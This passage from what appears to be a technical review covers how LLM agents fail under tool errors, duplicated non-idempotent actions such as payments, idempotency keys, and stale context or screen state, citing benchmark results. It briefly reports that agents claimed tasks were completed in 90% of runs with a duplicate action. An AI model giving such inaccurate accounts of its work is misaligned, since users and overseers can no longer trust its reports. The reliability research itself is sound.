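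The six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The two Qwen3.5 models offer the closest to a fair comparison. The larger has 11 times as many parameters, but without faults it completed 42.0% and 44.5% of the tasks in its two tests, while the smaller completed 41.5% and 38.0%. Differences between developers therefore account for much of the trend. Neither study shows whether a larger version of the same model would handle faults better.

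The scaffold may matter more than model size, though the evidence is also thin. In the MCP-Injector study, faults lowered the scores of agents in the LangChain scaffold by an average of 4.3 points out of 10. The drop was 0.9 points larger in the plan-and-execute scaffold (p = 0.048) and 0.8 points larger in the one built with OpenAI's software (p = 0.074). The plan-and-execute scaffold also encountered nearly four times as many faults per run as LangChain, because it made more calls. Its planner usually switched to a different tool after a failure, while agents in the other two more often stopped calling tools.

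### The same error delivered in different ways

A tool's error normally reaches the model as a tool result in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested whether where the error appears in the conversation affects what the agent does next. They used three kinds of error, each with a known correct response. After a transient error, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable error, such as a complaint about an empty field, it should correct the value. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user.

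The researchers then edited the conversation before the model's next turn. Some versions added a sentence of advice that matched the error, for example that retrying the same call should work. These were the main versions:

| Version | Failed call and its error | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | None |
| Advice in the tool result | Kept | At the end of the error message |
| Replacement | Removed | In a note, usually at the end of the user's request |
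| New message | Kept | In the same note, as a new user message after the error |

The researchers fixed their hypotheses, thresholds and analysis before collecting data, which prevents them from trying many comparisons and presenting the best-looking one as planned. They publicly registered only the part of the plan that covers seven mostly smaller models. For the rest, they kept local records of each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Outsiders can't use these records to confirm when the files were written.

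They also ran the models with greedy decoding on software that gives identical output for identical input, so differences between two versions of a conversation couldn't come from sampling. However, the results may not carry over to agents that use sampling, as most deployed agents do.

The first study tested six models with 60 scenarios for each kind of error. In the original version, five of the six models retried the call after at most 37% of transient errors. When a note in the user's request replaced the failed call, those five models nearly always took the right action after transient and fixable errors.

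The note had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases in the original version, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When the same note came in a new message after the error, the model stopped every time, so the 98-point difference between the two note conditions came from how the note was delivered. With Llama-3.1-8B, even an explicit order not to call any more tools worked only in a new message.

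Few other models were as sensitive to the delivery. The new message led to the right action more often than the replacement did, by 3.9 points across the seven mostly smaller models and 5.3 points across six mostly larger ones. Without the two Llama models that had failed to stop, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. These results don't support using one delivery for every model.

A test on real coding sessions gave larger gains. The researchers took 30 points at which an agent had called a tool and inserted each kind of error. With the new message, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took the right action in 56% of cases, up from about 21% with the original version, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 58%, up from about 23%. These gains reflect both the advice and its position, because the original version contains no advice. Woo and colleagues had predicted that the new message would also beat the replacement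 in this test. It did for Qwen3.6-27B (58% against 46%), but the difference for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was not statistically significant (56% against 51%, p = 0.58).

### Which remedies help with which faults

| Remedy | Faults it can help with | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Retries in code | Transient errors | No effect on permanent errors or wrong values |
| Clearer error messages | Any error the software can identify | Wrong advice can cause useless retries |
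| Warnings in the prompt | Mostly transient errors, and some wrong values | The agent still has to diagnose the fault |
| Orchestrators | Permanent errors, bad arguments, wrong values that a check can catch | They need a correct diagnosis and a reliable check |
| Training on failures | Potentially all of these | None of these studies tested it |

Retrying in code is the simplest way to handle a brief outage when the call is safe to repeat. Such retries may also have helped agents score highly under faults in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

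Woo and colleagues tested clearer error messages by building the messages' advice into the software that runs the model. The software had to recognize each error from its text, which is harder than working with known errors. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Most of the gain came from transient errors, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate, for instance, rose from 3% to 43%.

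The feature gave correct advice for only 30% of the explicit errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. A program that knew the exact kind of each fault scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool result, where the earlier studies had found advice less effective. Knowing what went wrong seems to matter more than where the advice appears. Tool developers are well placed to supply this information, because a tool's code can often distinguish an expired key from a busy server.

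On a second benchmark of 24 longer tasks, the feature made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues point out that it acts on a single decision, which may not be enough to change the result of a long task.

More detail in an error message doesn't always help. Woo and colleagues cite work by Ray and Goyal in which messages that listed the allowed alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50 for one model. But they also cite a study in which agents that write database queries did about as well with the database's raw errors as with more detailed feedback. Extra detail may help only when the raw error lacks what the agent needs.

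An orchestrator can choose a repair to fit the fault. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's version retries after a timeout, rewrites a malformed argument and looks for fresh evidence when its information is out of date. On their 100 synthetic tasks, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for replanning after every failure. Choosing the right repair first matters more when a system has only one attempt at recovery, and under that limit the gap widened to 94.0%, compared with 85.3% for retries alone and 88.2% for replanning.

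These figures come mainly from a controlled simulation of the recovery logic. Only a smaller second test used a live model to choose the tools and write the answers. Vague errors from real servers are harder to diagnose, as the 30% coverage in Woo and colleagues' test suggests.

Training could in principle teach an agent to diagnose faults without outside help. Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery may need its own training signals, and they cite Fission-GRPO, a method for learning to recover from execution errors. But they tested only finished models, so their results don't show what such training would add. A useful experiment would test the same model before and after training, using kinds of fault that were not in the training data. Otherwise, an agent could learn to recognize the simulator's error messages and still fail on a real airline's.

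## Retrying an action that may already have taken effect

Retrying a search that timed out does no harm, because the agent only ends up with two lists of flights. Retrying a payment can cost the passenger money. Suppose an agent pays $212 for flight A:

1. The agent sends the payment request.
2. The airline's server charges the card and records the payment.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent receives a timeout.
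4. The agent sends the payment again.
5. The server treats this as a new request and charges another $212.

If the connection had dropped before step 2, the server would have charged nothing and the retry would be correct. The request could also be waiting in a queue, in which case the charge appears a minute later. The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell from the error whether a retry is safe.

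The problem only affects actions that are not idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has a different effect from doing them once. These include charging a card and sending an email, but not running a search or setting a ticket's status to "closed".

### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work, in 25,930 runs across several experiments. Most of the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The table gives the share of runs in the main experiment that had a duplicate action. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

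| What happened | What the agent received | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect | Server error (500) | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before they retried. This works when the reply is lost, but not when the request is still on its way, because the action hasn't happened yet. GPT-6 Astra handled late requests best, duplicating 25% of them, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the last row there is no error to react to, and all eight models scored 74% or 75%. That figure probably reflects how many of the benchmark's actions lack protection against repeats.

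Asking the models for exactly one action also helped. Without that instruction, six of the models duplicated 71% of late requests, up from 58%. Automatic retries in the scaffold did more damage. Among runs with faults, they lowered the share in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the scaffold repeated the action before the model received any error.

### The idempotency key

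An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result and, if the same key arrives again, returns the stored result instead of acting a second time. In the example above, the server would answer the second payment request with the receipt for the first.

Stripe accepts idempotency keys on all POST requests, which can change data, and tells developers not to send them with GET requests, which only read it. If a request reuses a key with different parameters, the server returns an error. Stripe can delete a key after 24 hours, and it treats any request that uses the key after that deletion as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises developers to retry with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened.

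When Li offered keys on every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of 432 retries of late requests created a duplicate if they reused the original key, so the remaining risk comes from how the agent uses the key.

**The agent changes the key.** In two of Li's runs, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both runs produced a duplicate. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out how many times an action takes effect in each case:

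| What happened to the first request | Retry with original key | Retry with changed key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It finished, but a check doesn't show it yet | 1 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in all 40 trials when it had the original key and the rules for using it. When an added line offered a second, invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original in only 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was called an "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39 trials. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A scaffold can avoid the problem by storing the original key and attaching it to every retry. AWS also recommends passing the key, or one derived from it, to any agent that takes over part of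 the job.

If the agent changes an argument when it retries, Stripe's rule causes an error instead of a second charge. But some systems calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the agent rewords an email before retrying, or retries in the next block, the key changes and the system no longer recognizes the retry as a duplicate. Two intentional, identical purchases in the same block would get the same key, so the second could be mistaken for a retry.

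**The agent uses another tool.** tianpan.co's *Agent Idempotency* (2026) describes an agent that tries to book with one airline and then retries with another. The second airline has no record of the idempotency key from the first attempt, so the traveller may end up with two tickets.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol whose ordinary web interface requires a key that protects against repeated requests. The protocol's MCP version makes the key optional, so an agent can complete a purchase with a valid request that lacks this protection.

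### Preventing duplicates without recovering the task

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the runtime, the part of a scaffold that carries out an agent's actions. Two models, recorded as glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash, had each answered 24 test cases twice. Xu replayed these 96 answers in every trial, so the models played no part in handling faults. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case to its next status.

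The ten faults were an invalid authorization, a crash at either of two points before the action, a crash after it, a lost or delayed reply, a duplicate delivery, a pause or forced stop, a failure to record completion, a failure to save evidence, and tampering with that evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. On each system, 4,000 of the trials had no faults.

The full runtime checks authorization, records each action in a ledger before sending it, and attaches a stable idempotency key. After a crash, it checks on the server whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared the full runtime with three simpler runtimes that don't prevent repeats, and with versions that lacked the ledger, reconciliation or tamper-proof evidence. The table shows the results on Linux.

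| Runtime | Repeated action: crash afterwards or duplicate delivery | Outcome unknown: crash afterwards | Repeated action: reply lost or late | Outcome unknown: reply lost or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler runtime | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

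The Windows results were the same except for one missing trial. The last two columns come from a second round of tests, because the first round had no proof that the reply had been lost or delayed. The total of 66 repeats depends on the mix of actions, because the simpler runtimes repeated every alert and ticket update but no status change. The server rejected the second attempt at a status change because the case had already left the status it was supposed to move from.

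The bottom row explains the paper's title. Suppose the runtime crashes just after a payment. When it restarts, its ledger shows that the payment began but not that it finished. A runtime without reconciliation doesn't pay again, so the customer is charged once. But it can't confirm the payment, so any step that depends on the payment has to wait until somebody finds out what happened. The full runtime finds the payment on the server, marks it as complete and continues.

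This contrast follows largely from the design, since Xu removed the step that resolves unknown outcomes and then counted how many stayed unknown. The runtime also reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it with the same key. Li proves that resending with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect, as long as the server keeps the key and returns the original result. Xu's study therefore shows that recovery takes more than blocking repeats, but a key can still be part of it.

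When Xu removed the ledger and its related functions, no actions were duplicated, but all 170 actions in one comparison took effect without a record of completion. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200. Even the simplest authorization check blocked all 100 unauthorized actions. The full runtime detected all 89 confirmed cases of tampering, but it detected none when Xu removed the protection for evidence.

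The full runtime completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When it couldn't save evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it doesn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence. The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and its data are not public. Its thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases on a server that Xu controlled.

### Anomalies between agent and tool

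An agent that doesn't know whether its action took effect can retry, assume success or try to undo the action, and each choice can be wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists these three errors among eight anomalies. The other five can occur even when every reply arrives.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice |
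| Missing effect | The agent completes an order whose payment never went through |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent issues a refund without knowing whether the customer paid |
| Residue | The agent cancels a trip, but a non-refundable ticket remains |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the manager rejects the hire |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels |
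| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it |

In another of their examples, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. A test that checks each call separately would find no error.

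Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 MCP tools rather than running agents to measure how often these anomalies occur. The standard annotations let a developer mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no field for an idempotency key, a way to check the outcome or a way to undo the action. Some tools offer these functions, but an agent has to learn about them from each tool's documentation.

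### Counting side effects

An agent that makes the same reservation twice will pass an end-state check that only tests for a confirmed reservation. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had an agent record an invoice on simulated services with frequent faults. The agent passed the end-state check in 24 of 25 runs but repeated a write in 19 of the 25, so at least 18 runs passed despite a repeated write.

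Counting the reservations at the end is better, but it misses a duplicate that the agent has cancelled. Li's grader logs every effect and counts how many times each required action took effect during the run and how many of those effects remain at the end. If the agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, only one charge remains, but the log still shows two. The log also records repeats that leave no trace in the final state, such as the same ticket update applied twice. The tester should wait for delayed requests to finish before counting, or a second booking may appear after the agent has passed.

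The test should also include both lost requests, where the action never takes effect, and lost replies, where it does. With only lost requests, an agent could get a perfect score by always retrying, and with only lost replies, by never retrying. *RetryBench* scores the result separately from whether the agent had good reason to retry, because a retry with the wrong key can succeed by luck.

Duplicates are also worth counting when a scaffold already tries to prevent them. In *UndoBench* (2026), plain retries duplicated effects in 53.3% of trials with faults, and the idempotency-based method still did so in 45.4%.

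Users can't rely on the agent to point out the mistake. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

### Reading the state before retrying

Checking whether an action has taken effect is the easiest remedy to add, because it needs only a tool that can read the result. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put such a check in a wrapper around a Gemini Flash-Lite agent's tools. On a task that involved sending one welcome message, duplicates fell from 72% of runs to 20% at the highest fault level, and successes rose from 64% to 100%. However, their prompt told the agent without the wrapper to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The gain is therefore measured against deliberately careless retries, and an agent left to its own judgement might have done better than that baseline.

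The check also depends on up-to-date information. When the reply was lost and Li's agents checked before retrying, they duplicated the action in 0.8% of runs if the service showed changes immediately, but in 13.4% if its listings lagged.

Li gives a short proof that checking cannot fully solve the problem of late requests. Suppose that one request never takes effect and another takes effect after a delay *d*. Until the delay ends, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* in the first case must resend the request by time *T*. It will do the same in the second case, and if *d* is longer than *T* plus any lag in the listings, the original request will create a duplicate when it takes effect.

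Waiting before checking whether an action took effect helps if the maximum delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a scaffold that waited two minutes before checking performed the correct number of actions in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got the number right in only 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Idempotency keys that the scaffold attached automatically raised this to 94%, in a minute and a half.

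### Undoing the action or asking a person

A compensating action, such as a refund or cancellation, can repair some duplicates. It is safe only if the agent knows there is something to undo, or if the refund tool checks for the original payment itself. Some effects can't be undone. For example, the customer may have already read the second email, and a refund doesn't help someone whose first charge emptied the account.

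Asking a person whether the action took effect avoids guessing, if that person can find out. Li's simulated operator could see the true record and answered after 15 minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had arrived. When a service offered no way to check, the stronger models asked the operator in 87% of runs in which the action had taken effect, and duplicated it in 13%. When they could check, they usually relied on what they found, and duplicated unprotected actions in about 30%. A real operator would sometimes be slower or mistaken, so the results from asking the operator are probably close to the best case.

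An offer of automatic checks can also discourage an agent from asking the operator. One of Li's scaffolds included a notice that it would check before any repeated action. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs with late requests, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the scaffold couldn't detect a request that was still on its way either.

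## Observations that no longer match the world

Checking before acting helps only if the result is still true when the agent acts. In the nine-step flight booking, the fare the agent saw in step 2 may have changed by step 9, and nothing in its context would show the change.

### How a tool result goes out of date

A tool result normally stays in the context as plain text, and the model processes it again at every later step. The result has no date or expiry unless the tool or the scaffold adds one.

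Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition. Let oᵢ be the text that the agent received when it read a resource R at step i. This observation is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context but differs from what the agent would get by reading R again:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ is in the context at step j and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

The definition includes harmless changes, such as a corrected typo. A stale observation causes a failure only when the agent treats it as current and produces an output that conflicts with R.

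An agent's observations can become outdated when another person or agent changes something. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a coding agent reads a shop's settings file, which gives free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that the order doesn't qualify.

Time alone can also make an observation stale, as when a login code expires or an airline raises a fare overnight.

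The third cause is the agent's own action. If a flight has three free seats and the agent books two, the context still lists three as free. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases in a test, with users who gradually use up a limited resource and then ask for more than remains. The agent could work out how many seats are left from its own bookings, unless other customers are booking too.

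*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure, in which the model answers with the old value even though the context contains the new one.

### Forty questions about files that change

Liu and colleagues used ConcordBench-Pioneer to test the effect of stale observations. Its 40 tasks come from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several documents. The documents are files in a folder, and the agent can look for files, search their text, read them and submit an answer.

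Before each run, the benchmark replaces one or more of the sentences needed for the answer with plausible false ones, for example by changing a year. After the agent has read a false sentence, the benchmark restores the original in the file, but the false sentence remains in the agent's context. A run succeeds if the final answer matches the original correct answer.

The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40 for each model, the average number of steps and the total tokens used by all three models.

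| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files never change | 40 | 40 | 40 | 3.8 | 0.92 million |
| Files change, no warning | 20 | 15 | 24 | 4.9 | 1.56 million |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 4.9 | 1.66 million |
| Tool that shows the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 | 7.3 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4.7 | 1.42 million |

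All three models answered every question correctly when the files never changed, so the questions weren't too hard for them. When the files changed without a warning, they answered between 15 and 24 correctly. Many of GLM 5.2's wrong answers repeated the altered number, year or name. The agent had no reason to suspect a change, so these failures reflect what the scaffold left out more than the model's reasoning.

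Alerts helped mainly when they led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread one after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. The tool that shows the old and new text worked better because the benchmark blocked the agent from answering until it had used the tool after the latest change. This requirement also made it the most expensive method.

Concord, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, repairs the context itself:

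1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which file and lines it came from, and which version of the file.
2. When the file changes, Concord finds every recorded result that includes the changed lines.
3. If the change is small, such as a new number in a sentence, Concord corrects the text in the context. If it is larger, Concord removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

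Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the comparison tool and 9% fewer than when the context was left alone, but 55% more than when the files never changed.

The evidence that Concord is more accurate than the comparison tool is weaker for Claude and DeepSeek than for GLM. The agent solved every task with Concord, but with the comparison tool it failed four tasks using Claude, nine using GLM and two using DeepSeek. Only the difference for GLM is statistically significant by an exact McNemar's test (p = 0.004). A perfect score on 40 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%, by the Wilson interval.

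The test favours Concord in several ways. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague saved from an ordinary text editor. Most of the altered sentences presumably differ from the originals by a few words, which is the easiest kind of change to repair. The changes made during the run also restore true facts, which a model may remember from its training. If they had replaced true facts with false ones, that memory would have favoured the stale answer.

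The agents also only answered questions, and they had no shell for checking when a file last changed. The 40 tasks show that stale text can cause wrong answers and that repairing the text can prevent them when the scaffold detects every change. The tasks didn't measure how often files change while real agents work, or test how well Concord handles databases and web pages.

### The gap between checking and acting

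Security researchers call the gap between checking a condition and relying on it time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) treats the model's reasoning over a screenshot as the check and the later mouse click as the use. Most of this research is about attackers who exploit the gap, but an ordinary price update can cause the same error. There is also little research on agents. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers in this category.

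*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the reference solution reads some data and later acts as if the data hasn't changed. These are opportunities for failure, since nobody changed the data between the read and the action.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected only 14% of the gaps in the agent's own plans. Combining two tools into one worked better. It cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read the first result before the second call.

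The share of runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8% with all three remedies. The 12% seems to conflict with the 55 of 66 plans that the researchers labelled by hand, but it probably includes only the gaps the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight runs, or 12% of 66.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) tested what happens when a web page changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues ran ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 while the model is thinking and $700 by the time the agent clicks "buy".

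All ten agents failed every case in which a value such as a price or stock level changed, or a code or puzzle expired. Seven also failed every case in which a pop-up appeared or the layout shifted. The other three select page elements by identifier instead of screen position, so their clicks still reached the intended button. Selecting by identifier doesn't help when a price changes, because the click still buys the ticket at the changed price.

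Such results don't estimate how often a real booking would go wrong, because the purpose-built pages schedule their changes to fall in the gap. If a fare changes at random λ times an hour on average, the probability that it changes within t hours is:

P(change) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If the fare changes once an hour, it has an 8% chance of changing in the five minutes after the agent reads it, but only a 0.3% chance in the first ten seconds. Such a rare error can still matter if the agent makes thousands of bookings.

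Jiang and colleagues added a check immediately before each action. While the model plans the action, software in the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. If there are any, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. With ten runs per case, the check reduced the share of cases with a failure from 100% to zero, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the click, compared with about ten seconds of planning.

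Every case contained a change, so software that cancelled every action would also have scored zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger unnecessary alerts, but they didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the check would interrupt. The check also can't detect a fare that has changed on the airline's server but not yet on the page.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to screen evidence that was stale, never existed or didn't belong to the live target, but this total doesn't separate the stale cases from the rest.

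### When looking again takes too long

An agent that rereads the screen can still act on outdated information, because the screen may change again while the model processes the new image. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured this with simple tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon, under three conditions. In Paused, the screen does not change until the agent acts. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing images as in a live run, but an action that was right for the first image still counts. In Live, the action must be right when it arrives.

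Agents using the open model Qwen3.8-27B clicked the balloon every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live when it moved at 8 pixels per second, even though they met the deadline. In Live, the model chose the right place to click, but the balloon had left by the time the click arrived. The comparison with Replay shows that the changing images didn't confuse the model.

Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that happens while the model is thinking. The table shows successes out of 100.

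| Change | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. With the slowly moving balloon, rerunning it turned a success into a failure because the second model call added as much as 6.1 seconds. An update took about a millisecond, but the researchers had to write a separate one for each kind of task. An update also can't help when the agent needs a different action, such as when a trading signal switches from buy to sell.

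A fare usually stays the same for longer than a model call takes, so an agent that checks the price again will probably get one it can still use.

### Models' sense of elapsed time

An agent that can't detect a change could still judge whether an observation is old enough to check again, based on how quickly that kind of fact tends to change. A share price may be out of date within seconds, while a published regulation may stay valid for years.

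Cheng and colleagues tested this judgement with a dataset called TicToc. It contains 1,864 user-agent conversations, each ending in a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long delay before the last question. Human annotators chose whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference.

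The score is the average of two rates: how often the model calls a tool when people would, and how often it answers directly when people would. Suppose a model calls the tool in 80% of the cases where people prefer a call, and answers directly in 40% of the cases where people prefer a direct answer. Its score is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

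Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of each conversation then look identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, including when people thought a call unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of turns to estimate how much time had passed.

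Timestamps may have helped so little because the models rarely considered them. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts, which the researchers could read, contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. Training small open models on part of the dataset produced much larger gains on scenarios outside the training set.

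These are 2025 models, and the score measures agreement with human preferences, not whether the facts had changed. *ChronoState* (2026) instead supplies the elapsed time to the model through a channel outside the visible prompt, but does not use a full agent loop.

### Environments that keep moving

Some benchmarks let the environment change throughout the task. In Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), agents use a simulated phone with 12 apps, and the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes.

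GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.0% on these timed tasks, although it had the best score on ordinary multi-step tasks (69.2%). With minimal reasoning, it scored 5.2%. When the researchers stopped counting response time, the high-effort version rose to 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow responses therefore caused much of the failure, but both models still failed most of the tasks when response time didn't count.

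Gaia2 also has tasks in which plans change, such as when a friend proposes a different meeting time. The best scores on these tasks were about 40%. However, the scaffold adds notifications of important events to the context before each model call. An agent that receives a notification and doesn't adjust its plan has failed to use the update, which is a different problem from never receiving it.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a change partway through makes the original plan fail. For example, the cheapest flight may become more expensive before the agent books it. Before accepting a task, the researchers ran the original plan and confirmed that it failed after the change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%. Hui and colleagues list acting on outdated state as one of three recurring errors, alongside misjudging what has changed and not checking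 the revised plan. Any of the three can lower the overall score, so it doesn't measure how often agents miss a change.

Newer models also struggle with timing. *Words to World* (2026) reports results from a smart-home simulator that keeps running while the agent thinks. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 tasks, and Codex met them on 8 with Astra and 8 with Sol. A two-task difference is too small to rank the agents. To isolate the effect of a changing environment, a tester needs the same tasks with and without changes. *DynaWeave* (2026) supports this comparison by adding events to existing static tasks.

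### The costs of keeping observations current

The simplest remedy is for the agent to read the information again before a consequential action, which requires no special software. In the nine-step booking, the agent would repeat the fare search once, just before it confirms. This adds one tool call and usually one model call, and the fare could still change in the short gap between the search and the confirmation. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a version for desktop agents, in which a model compares the screenshot the agent used for planning with the current screen, on which a circle marks where the agent is about to click.

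A service can close the remaining gap by making the check part of the action. For example, an airline could accept a request to book flight A only if the fare is still $212. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar feature for browsers, in which a click succeeds only if the button and its surroundings still match the agent's description. The agent can't add this feature because the check has to run inside the service or the browser.

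Timestamps take up few tokens and work with any tool, but the model still has to judge whether an observation is out of date, and the TicToc results suggest that many models do this poorly. A scaffold could apply fixed age limits instead, such as five minutes for fares and a day for airport addresses. Somebody has to choose those limits, and a file that changes one second after the agent reads it will still count as fresh until its limit expires.

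If the scaffold invalidates a result when its source changes, it doesn't have to guess how long the result will stay valid, and the agent rereads only what has changed. The scaffold must record where each result came from, and the source must report changes or allow frequent checks. This is practical for files in a folder that the scaffold controls, but harder for an airline's fares. Checking fares every minute would require many of the calls that reusing results was meant to avoid.

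Removing old tool results prevents the agent from reusing their text, whether or not anyone has detected a change. But it also discards facts that are still true, so the agent has to fetch them again or work without them. Concord removes text only when the source is known to have changed substantially, so its results don't show how well removal by age would work. Removal also leaves the agent's own messages in place. If the agent wrote "flight A is cheapest at $212" at step 3, deleting the search result from step 2 won't remove the price from that message.

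### What a summary does to an old fact

Scaffolds often shorten a long context by replacing older text with a summary. One reason, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), is that a model's reasoning can deteriorate even before the context window is full.

Suppose the context contains a search result from 10:02 that lists flight A at $212 and flight B at $230. A summary of that context might record only that the agent has searched for flights. Without the stale prices, the agent must search again before it can book, which takes an extra call but is fairly safe.

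A summary such as "Flight A is the cheapest, at $212" is riskier because it keeps the price but drops the time and source, so neither the model nor the scaffold can determine how old the price is or where to check it. A summary such as "Next step: confirm flight A" omits the price but keeps the decision based on it, so a rule that deletes old fares would have nothing to delete. Liu and colleagues state that Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on stale observations.

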